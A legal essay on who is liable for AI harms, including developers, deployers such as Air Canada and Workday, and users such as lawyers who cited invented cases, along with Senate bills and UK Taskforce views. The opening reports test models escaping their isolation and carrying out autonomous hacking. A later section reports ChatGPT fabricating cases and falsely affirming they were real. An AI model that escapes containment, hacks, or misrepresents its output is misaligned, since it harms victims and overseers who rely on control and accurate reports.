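Finding a defendant is easier here than in most AI cases. The developer trained the model, ran the test and decided how well to isolate it, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Failing to isolate the model properly would be ordinary carelessness. Developers also cannot easily call a further escape unforeseeable now that several have happened. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's position on autonomous acts therefore applies especially strongly to them. The Taskforce also points to the supervision that a developer exercised or should have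 exercised, Pinsent Masons reports.

The harder issue is whether the developer owed these victims a duty to avoid causing them financial loss. A company that suffers a break-in pays for investigators and repairs and loses working time. English and American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between strangers, because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an indefinite number of people. Courts also disagree about whether damaged data counts as damaged property. The restriction on claims for financial loss would not apply if a model had disabled a hospital's ventilators and a patient had died.

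Product liability helps these victims less. The EU Directive excludes claims by companies, and a developer could also argue that it never put an experimental model on the market. Laws against hacking are also hard to apply because they generally require intent. The law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, though he thought state tort law was flexible enough to deal with such incidents (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

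### The Senate proposals

In mid-September, American senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power might prevent some accidents, but it would not by itself compensate people who were harmed.

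On 29 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He had already used the word "reckless" for how OpenAI ran one test and for its reported failure to contain the damage once it found out (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes a plan to introduce it.

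*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill on AI agent liability that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

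This test for developers is stricter than the word "reckless" suggests. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never considered whether its agent could hack might not be reckless. It could still be liable under a "should have known" test, which is essentially negligence. Negligence is a reasonable basis for compensation but a severe one for prison sentences, which Murphy threatened in the headline of the announcement.

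LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested Congress go further by letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue developers and deployers directly, and by making both strictly liable when such an attack leads to death or serious physical injury. Under strict liability, a bereaved family would not have to prove what went wrong at the developer. Companies with only financial losses could sue, but without the benefit of strict liability.

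President Trump and many Republicans oppose these ideas because they want to hold back on regulation to compete with China. Roll Call reports that on the day Hawley announced his plan, technology executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Victims cannot enforce a commitment in court if it is only morally binding.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward another proposal in the House of Representatives, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law would most help people like the father, who are injured by an answer that somebody else requested.

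### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could also impose strict liability on some developers without waiting for Congress. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A 2010 volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
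2. The activity is not in common usage.

The first condition explains why the category is narrow. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, and negligence law already gave people enough reason to take that care. In his view, strict liability is useful when care is not enough and the only remedy is to do less of the activity or move it elsewhere.

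If better isolation would have prevented the test incidents, they resemble the tank car leak. But LaCasse reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing mostly agreed that developers will eventually be unable to control the most advanced systems. If they are right, care will not be enough to prevent harm. A developer that defends a negligence claim by arguing that no precaution could have stopped its model is also making the case for strict liability.

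The second condition, that the activity be uncommon, is harder to judge. Very few companies train the most advanced models, but large numbers of people use the results every day. The *Restatement* treats the transmission of electricity as common even though only a few companies do it, because power lines run everywhere. A developer would make the same argument about chatbots. The victim's lawyer would define the activity more narrowly, as running highly autonomous models whose abilities nobody has fully tested.

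Training, testing and release also carry different risks. A model that is still in training and cannot reach the outside world poses no physical danger, but an autonomous model with tools and an internet connection might endanger people even while it is still in a laboratory. Release looks more like selling a product, and courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to sales. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the marketing of handguns, because the harm came from what other people did with them.

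The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, and combines this with a proposal on punitive damages. His argument is plausible for systems that could cause physical disasters by acting on their own, but it does not fit the pharmacy's chatbot, because a dosage check would remove most of the danger.

England's nearest equivalent, the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), makes landowners strictly liable when an extraordinary use of their land lets something dangerous escape. A program that leaves its server escapes only figuratively. The rule also protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so it would be of little use to the victims of an AI system.

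### Reasons to limit developer liability

Other people often change a model after its developer has finished with it, by retraining it on their own data, giving it new instructions or connecting it to tools the developer never saw. The EU Directive deals with part of this problem by treating anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others or puts it into service, as its manufacturer. The maker of a component can also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product. If the pharmacy instructed the model never to mention maximum doses, the developer should not have to pay for the result.

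Open weights make the problem worse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. If developers had to pay for everything that strangers do with a model, they could stop releasing it freely, and researchers and small firms would lose the most.

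The opposite rule is risky too, because it could reward developers for giving up control. Under the Directive, a developer that can no longer update a model may escape liability for defects that appear later. The English rule for dangerous animals avoids this result by keeping the person who released the animal liable. Negligence law can have a similar effect if courts assess the developer's conduct at the time of release. Publishing a model may itself have been careless if it was obvious that people would remove the safeguards and that the unprotected model could cause serious injuries.

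The most common objection to developer liability in American politics is that it would hold back innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), for example, contends that Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The objection has a sound economic basis, because a developer collects only a small part of the benefit when its model helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, but under wide liability it could have to pay for all the harm when the model misleads one. It might then withdraw useful medical features. The European Union predicted the opposite in its preamble, that clearer liability would encourage people to adopt AI. Neither prediction is evidence, and the effect is likely to depend on how much developers have to pay and whether they can insure against it.

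Judges and juries may also struggle to evaluate a model's design. To apply the risk-utility test, they might have to decide whether a different training method would have prevented one wrong answer without causing others, or whether a model that refuses more medical questions is safer overall. They would decide this after seeing an injured man in court, which makes any error look easier to avoid than it was. Courts face the same difficulty with drugs and aircraft, and rely on expert witnesses and official standards to overcome it. AI has fewer settled standards, and the technology may have changed greatly by the time of the trial.

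This objection is strongest when the father asks a court to redesign a general-purpose model. But a judge needs no expertise in machine learning to see that a dosage tool should check its answers against a reference book. The pharmacy may be best placed to add that check, since it knew its customers would ask about doses, whereas the model company may have supplied the same model to thousands of businesses that never mention medicine.

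## Liability of the deployer

The best-known ruling against a business that deployed a chatbot involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly suggested that customers could buy a ticket first and apply for the discount afterwards. Moffatt booked, the airline refused the discount, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, as Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims.

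According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page on bereavement travel. The airline mainly argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for itself, which it called "a remarkable submission". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the decision, which found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have failed even if an employee had given the information, because companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers.

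The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that it also held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in total. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts. Lenczner Slaght (2024) adds that apparently nobody gave evidence about the kind of chatbot or who had designed it. The case therefore does not show whether an airline would be liable if it could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

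Blaming the chatbot, as Air Canada did, has worked no better since. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in 2026 that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The Munich court that ruled against Google that year treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, and a California statute bars a version of this excuse. It is harder to decide whether a deployer should be liable when it has been careful.

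### The employer analogy

A pharmacy is liable for its pharmacists' careless advice even if it trained them well, so it seems odd that the pharmacy could avoid liability by giving the same job to a chatbot.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, builds a theory of liability on this comparison, using *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Lior would treat an AI system as an agent that is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay damages, so the human or company acting as its principal always pays. Calling the system an agent gives it no rights or duties of its own.

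She argues that only the principal will respond to the threat of liability, since an AI system has nothing to lose and its victims usually cannot protect themselves. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. That last decision matters because courts in negligence cases mostly examine how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it less. A pharmacy that had to pay for every careless answer might limit its chatbot to questions about opening hours and have its staff answer questions about doses.

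Lior also considers analogies with products, animals and electronic persons, and concludes that each leads back to a human who controls the system. But several parties can control the same AI system. The pharmacy decides which customers the chatbot serves, while the model company decides how the model works. The employer analogy fits the pharmacy best, because the chatbot does the work of a pharmacist whom the pharmacy would have employed.

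The analogy supports a narrower rule than it first appears to, because employers are liable only for their employees' torts, not for all the harm they do. If a pharmacist recommends the standard dose and the customer has an allergy that nobody could have known about, neither the pharmacist nor the pharmacy is liable. To apply the analogy to a chatbot, a court would need a way to decide when the chatbot's conduct was careless. The obvious test is whether a human who gave the same answer would have been careless, and by that test the father would win.

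The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects the view that deployers are vicariously liable for their chatbots under English law. According to Mishcon de Reya, the reason is that a chatbot is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort. American law presents a similar obstacle, because the commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

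Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, tries to remove this obstacle by creating a legal category of "pure legal agents", machines whose conduct a court could judge to be tortious even though they are not persons. Deployers would be liable for torts their machines commit in the course of deployment, as employers are for torts their employees commit in the course of employment. He prefers this to the strict liability that applies to explosives because autonomous machines may be safer than the people they replace. He writes about physical machines, such as self-driving cars, but the reasoning seems to apply to chatbots too.

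Adopting Huberman's category would be a large step for a judge, who would have to accept that something other than a person can commit a tort. A legislature would not need the category, because it could make deployers liable whenever a human employee would have been careless to do what the AI system did.

### Duties that a deployer cannot delegate

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in the final version of its Legal Statement, presents non-delegable duties as a different route for victims. The holder of such a duty stays liable even if someone or something else carries it out. The Taskforce's examples include an employer's duty to provide its employees with a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients.

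An NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, might buy an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the Trust has taken responsibility for providing. The Trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in using the tool. It may then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, as Mills & Reeve note.

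This approach does not require the AI system to be a legal person, because the duty belongs to the Trust throughout, but it may still require someone to have been careless. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty because she was vulnerable, was in the school's care and had no control over how the school met its obligations. The court's test also requires the contractor to have been negligent in the delegated task itself. If the developer of the diagnostic tool was as careful as the Trust, a court would have to decide whether the tool's mistake can itself count as a failure of care.

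It is also uncertain whether the pharmacy owed the father a non-delegable duty. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed such a duty to a patient treated by self-employed dentists, so the principle extends beyond hospitals. A pharmacy that dispensed the father's prescription might owe him the same duty. It is less likely to owe one to a man whose daughter typed a question into its website, because he was never in its care.

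The employer analogy and non-delegable duties can therefore lead to different results. Suppose a warehouse firm chooses a robot carefully, but the supplier's careless programming error makes the robot swing its arm into an employee and a visiting customer. A human worker who did that would have been careless, so under the employer analogy the firm must compensate both victims. Under non-delegable duties, it must compensate the employee, to whom it owes a safe system of work, but probably not the customer. The employee could also rely on a 1969 English statute that makes employers liable for defects in work equipment that are a third party's fault, even when nobody can identify the third party.

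The employer analogy occasionally gives claimants less protection than a non-delegable duty does. If the NHS Trust's tool misses a faint tumour that a competent radiologist might also have missed, the analogy gives the patient no claim, because a human who missed it would not have been careless. But the Trust could be liable for breach of its non-delegable duty if the tool missed the tumour because the developer had carelessly left similar scans out of its training data.

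### When the vendor is the employer's agent

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs also rely on agency, but they argue that the agent is the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

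Federal laws against employment discrimination cover an employer and "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, which allege that the software disadvantaged protected groups regardless of intent. She reasoned that Workday did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her concern that companies could otherwise escape liability by saying they had handed hiring to "someone else (or here, artificial intelligence)".

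Workday is a company that can be sued, so the objection about legal personality does not arise. It is harder to show that Workday is the employers' agent, because an agent acts subject to its principal's control and the employers cannot see how Workday's tools reach their scores. Cheng-chi Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the law requires only a right of control, which a principal can have without using it. Employers can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Chang would count as agents only vendors whose software carries weight in the decision, not those that merely supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

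In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claims against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that claims under California's own employment law could also go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, so Workday can be liable whether or not its customers are. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

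Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the plaintiffs' collective action and refuse their request for wider class actions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, each choosing and configuring the features in dispute. If the employers' settings explain most of the rejections, that would weaken both the case for one large lawsuit and the claim that Workday took part in the decisions. Lin will hear the motion to break up the collective action on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

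*Mobley* adds a defendant, but the employers remain liable for their own hiring practices. Its reasoning depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes, so it would not help the father directly.

### Statutes that bar the autonomy defence

California has barred one version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law therefore covers deployers as well as developers.

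The same section preserves any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. A Californian pharmacy could not avoid liability by saying that the chatbot chose the dose itself, but it could still argue that it had tested the chatbot properly, that the father would have taken the same dose anyway, or that the daughter had ignored a clear warning. AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable, and the father would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

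AB 316 is less clear about cases where an AI system does something truly strange. A deployer could describe the same event as the system acting autonomously, a defense the statute bars, or as unforeseeable, a defense it allows. The natural reading is that the deployer cannot rely on the system's autonomy alone and must explain what it could and could not have foreseen. The statute therefore leaves Matthias's responsibility gap open for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

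Connecticut's SB 5 is narrower. Since 1 October 2026, according to Mills, it has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. This probably changes few outcomes, since American employers were already liable for screening tools with a discriminatory effect, but it saves applicants from arguing the point.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives most of its duties to the provider of an AI system, which is roughly the developer. Article 25 transfers those duties to a deployer in three situations, all of which involve high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or certain medical uses:

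- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. A pharmacy that sets one up to recommend doses may have become one too, if the result counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The pharmacy would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation and accuracy tests, among other things.

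The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A model company can therefore avoid this duty by including a sentence in its terms of use, which leaves the pharmacy with a provider's obligations and little help in meeting them.

Article 25 matters to the father's claim because, under the revised Product Liability Directive, a breach of the Act's safety requirements can trigger a presumption that the product was defective. The article does not itself entitle him to compensation. As adopted, the Act applies most of its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

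### What reasonable care requires

Where no statute or non-delegable duty applies, the deployer's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. In Mandagere's summary of the Taskforce's approach, a court will often examine how the deployer chose and tested the system, and whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task at all. Expert evidence and industry guidance will help judges decide what was reasonable.

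A deployer choosing a system should find out what the developer built it to do and where it is known to fail. A pharmacy that picked a general-purpose model because it was slightly cheaper than one tested on medicines would have trouble defending the choice. Declining to use AI can also be careless. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does without a highly effective, reasonably priced tool for finding tumours.

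Testing has to match the size of the risk. Suppose one in 10,000 of the chatbot's dosage answers is dangerous, and the pharmacy tries 300 questions before launch. The chance that all 300 answers are safe is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the test would almost certainly miss the problem. The pharmacy would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. No pharmacist could mark that many answers by hand, but a program could compare them with a standard reference in an afternoon. A court could reasonably expect a national chain to do this, and might expect a single shop to buy a system that somebody else had tested this way.

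Supervision is useful only if the supervisor can spot the mistakes. A pharmacist who reads each answer will notice an absurd dose, but may approve one that is only slightly too high. The Taskforce suggests that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty of care if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect.

Supervision also includes keeping records. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to write down why they used an AI tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer. English courts can interpret the evidence in the victim's favour when the defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove. The Taskforce thinks they may do so when someone in the supply chain should have logged an AI system's inputs but did not. A pharmacy that deletes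 its chat logs every night may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

Finally, the deployer has to correct errors once it learns of them. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If it had left the chatbot unchanged, the next customer would have had a much stronger case, because the airline could no longer claim the mistake was unexpected. A pharmacy that hears of one overdose should switch off its chatbot's dosage answers until it knows the cause.

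### Can a deployer answer for a model it cannot inspect?

Deployers object that most of them cannot inspect or repair the model. The pharmacy does not have the training data and could not interpret the model's weights if it had them. The developer may also replace the model overnight, so that last month's tests no longer apply to the chatbot customers are using. On this view, making the pharmacy pay puts the cost on the party least able to prevent the harm.

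The Taskforce's own analysis lends some support to this. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. An employer can also influence its staff in ways that a deployer cannot influence a model. It can explain to a pharmacist why an answer was wrong, and the pharmacist has a career to protect.

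A deployer does not need to understand how a model works to limit the harm it does. Employers cannot observe a pharmacist's reasoning either, so they check qualifications, review work and keep beginners away from dangerous tasks. A pharmacy that chose to offer dosage answers from a model can block those questions, send them to a pharmacist or check the answers against a reference. It can also rerun its tests of the model on a schedule, or pay for a version that does not change without notice.

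The other reply is that deployers can bargain with the developer for warranties about accuracy, advance notice of updates, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the deployer's losses. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advises employers to review indemnities and audit rights in their contracts for hiring tools. A hospital group that spends millions with a supplier may well get the terms it asks for.

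A small pharmacy probably will not recover most of what it owes from the model company. It accepts the company's standard terms with a click, and those terms might limit the company's liability to the past year's fees. If the pharmacy pays $6,000 a year and owes the father $100,000, it would recover at most $6,000 under the contract and bear the other $94,000. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* warns that a firm building applications may also be unable to pass its risk back to the company that supplies its model.

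The objection has little force in a negligence claim, because a pharmacy that did everything it reasonably could with an opaque model was not careless and does not have to pay. It has more force against the employer analogy and non-delegable duties, which can make a careful deployer pay for a flaw that only the developer could have found. Even then, the father should not have to wait while the two companies argue about whose flaw it was. The pharmacy is the business he can identify, and it earned money from the service. If the flaw was in the model, the better remedy is to let the pharmacy claim against the model company, without allowing standard terms to cap that claim at a year's fees.

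## Liability of the user

The daughter in the pharmacy case typed the question and passed on the answer, so the pharmacy and the model company may both argue that she should pay for her father's illness. She was probably not careless, because she asked a pharmacy about a medicine and had no reason to think its answer needed checking. Users have weaker defences if they want to cause harm, rely on an output they should have checked, publish an output to other people, or let an AI agent act for them unsupervised.

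### Users who intend harm

Suppose a relative who wanted the father out of his house had asked the chatbot for a harmful dose and passed it off as a doctor's advice. The father must prove that the relative meant to make him ill, or knew that illness was practically certain, and that the false advice caused it. The relative has almost no defence, because a person who injures someone on purpose is liable whatever tool they use. Collecting damages may be harder, because liability insurance generally excludes harm the policyholder intended. Victims therefore often look to the developer, who may be liable if it could have foreseen and prevented the misuse.

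Sometimes the user's intent is clear but the law does not cover the injury. *Whodunit?*, a 2026 law-journal article by Pearson, describes a high school student in Levittown, New York, who used an AI website to make explicit images of his classmates. No New York law made the fake images a crime, and he could be punished only for an offence involving a real photograph on his phone. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish such images. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that passed the Senate in 2024, would let victims sue the users who generate the images, but not the software's developers.

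### Lawyers who filed invented cases

A claim against a user who relied carelessly on an output is an ordinary negligence claim. A consumer who believed a plausible answer from a respectable source has a strong defence, but a professional usually has a weak one because clients pay professionals to check things.

The best-documented examples involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Pearson reports that one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, said he "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases". He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and criticised them for filing the fake cases and for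 defending them after others had questioned whether they existed.

Many lawyers have made the same mistake since. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 such cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. In March, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026). New Mexico's highest court has fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT made up (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

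In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), the client suffered most from its lawyer's false citations. According to Judge Failla, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable, a company facing claims of trademark infringement, filed a brief in which fourteen of about sixty cited cases did not exist. When she ordered him to explain, he compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and attributed to *Mata* a sentence that does not appear in it. He then proposed another brief, which cited another non-existent case. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered default judgment against Affable without ruling on its arguments, relying on an old rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client.

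Such penalties are sanctions, not damages, and courts impose them to protect their own proceedings. Under the federal rule, a sanction may not exceed what is needed to deter similar conduct, and the money usually goes to the court or the other side. In what appears to be the same case, a judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

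Some courts base the sanction on the loss caused. In June 2026 Michigan's Court of Appeals ordered a lawyer to pay actual damages and expenses after he cited invented precedents while representing a patient who was suing a hospital (Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026)). The patient still did not get a new trial.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable would probably have to sue Feldman for malpractice to recover its own losses. It would need to prove that he was careless and that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, but not that he acted in bad faith. If the other defendants in the lawsuit win on arguments that Affable could also have made, Affable will have good evidence of what it lost because of the fake citations.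 The passenger in *Mata* would find it harder to prove such a loss, because the judge dismissed his claim as filed too late, and real precedents would probably not have saved it.

English law applies similar standards. According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects lawyers to understand an AI system before they use it for a client, test it for the task and review its output. A lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of success should tell the client, but doing so does not excuse careless work. A solicitor who puts confidential material into an insecure system also likely breaches their duty.

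The Taskforce's warning about failing to use AI covers lawyers as well as radiologists. In its example, a solicitor in a large commercial dispute fails to advise the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a huge number of documents. If the tool would have done in a weekend what took junior lawyers four months, the client could claim the unnecessary fees. This is consistent with the cases on invented citations, because the test in both is what a competent member of the profession would have done.

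### When the careless user is also the victim

Users who injure themselves by relying on an output may face a defence of contributory negligence, which reduces a victim's damages to reflect their share of responsibility. The Taskforce added this subject to the final version of its Legal Statement. In English law the defence "can reduce but not extinguish liability", as Pinsent Masons quotes it. The court considers how careless the victim was and how much that carelessness contributed to the harm.

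The Taskforce's example is an AI system that suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A driver who knows of the danger crosses anyway, gets stuck and sues for the cost of recovering the car. If that cost £2,000 and the court held the driver 60% responsible, the driver would receive £800. A visitor who followed the same directions in the dark, with no sign of sand ahead, might recover the full amount. The Taskforce also mentions users who ignore an AI system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. It thinks courts are more likely to reduce the damages of commercial users.

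The father might lose part of his award if he ignored a maximum dose printed on the packet. A court that held him 20% responsible would reduce the award from $100,000 to $80,000. Any carelessness by his daughter would not count as his, so the pharmacy would have to argue that she was a second wrongdoer who should bear part of the loss.

### Users who repeat a falsehood

Suppose the daughter writes on a neighbourhood blog that her father's doctor has lost her licence, repeating the chatbot's false claim. The doctor could sue her for defamation. In the United States, the doctor would usually have to prove that the daughter had been at least careless. In England, the doctor would not have to prove carelessness but would have to show serious harm to her reputation. In both countries, someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who invented it, so it is no defence that the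 claim came from a chatbot.

American users may have another defence, because Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service as well as its provider. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly libellous article. The daughter could argue that the model company created the sentence about the doctor and that she only reposted it. The reasoning that denies the company immunity would therefore help her. This defence appears untested for chatbot outputs, and it would be weaker if her prompts or edits had helped produce the falsehood.

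Pearson would give users more protection. He imagines an elderly blogger with a few dozen readers who uses AI, perhaps unknowingly, to gather news. The AI invents a scandal, the post goes viral and the blogger faces defamation suits. Pearson proposes a negligence shield, under which users would not be liable for an AI system's wrongs unless they were at least reckless. He defines recklessness narrowly, as thinking of the possible harm and ignoring it. A claimant could also defeat the shield by proving that the user:

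- had technical knowledge of AI;
- had already seen the same model commit a similar wrong; or
- deliberately chose an AI system that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

Where the shield applies, liability would move to the company that developed the AI system, or to the company that marketed it if that was a different one. Pearson argues that ordinary people cannot predict how a model will fail, so fear of liability would also deter them from harmless uses. A company can observe mistakes across all its users and block only the dangerous requests.

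The blogger is a sympathetic defendant, but the same protection would cover Schwartz. By his own account, it never occurred to him that ChatGPT might invent cases, and he was no expert in AI. His client could not have sued him over the original brief, because Pearson makes no exception for professionals. If recklessness depends on what the user thought of at the time, users get more protection the less they think about what they are doing.

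Pearson finds a precedent for the shield in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a judge declined to sanction a lawyer for citing cases invented by Google's chatbot Bard, although the lawyer had been "perhaps even grossly negligent". But the judge declined because sanctions required bad faith, and his ruling did not bar clients from suing careless lawyers for damages.

Companies could also easily remove the shield. Pearson suggests that a compulsory tutorial would teach users enough about AI for them to lose the shield's protection. Every developer would have a reason to introduce one, and a blogger who clicked through it without learning much would be liable again. Ordinary negligence law handles the American case better, since a court can expect less checking from an amateur with forty readers than from a newspaper.

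### Personal agents

Personal AI agents can now buy things, send email and browse the web for their owners. Because nobody is vicariously liable for software, a person harmed by an agent must usually prove that its owner was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. The owner's defence is strong if a well-designed agent did something bizarre during a narrow task, but weak if the owner gave the agent wide powers and never checked what it did.

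In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a framework for the cases in between. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act together when their plans interlock and each responds to the other. Yao claims only that AI agents behave enough like partners for people to trust them as if they shared plans. Harm often occurs when the agent departs from what the user had in mind, so Yao asks who planned the harmful step and applies the closest rule that courts already use for people.

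| Who planned the harmful step | Closest existing rule | The user's position |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who controlled the AI step by step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings | Responsible for careless use, but not for a defect in the tool |
| The agent, which chose how to reach the user's goal | A client who hires an independent contractor | Usually not liable for methods the user neither controlled nor approved |
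| The AI, which gave advice that the user carried out | A professional who relies on a consultant | Liable for failing to question the advice, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
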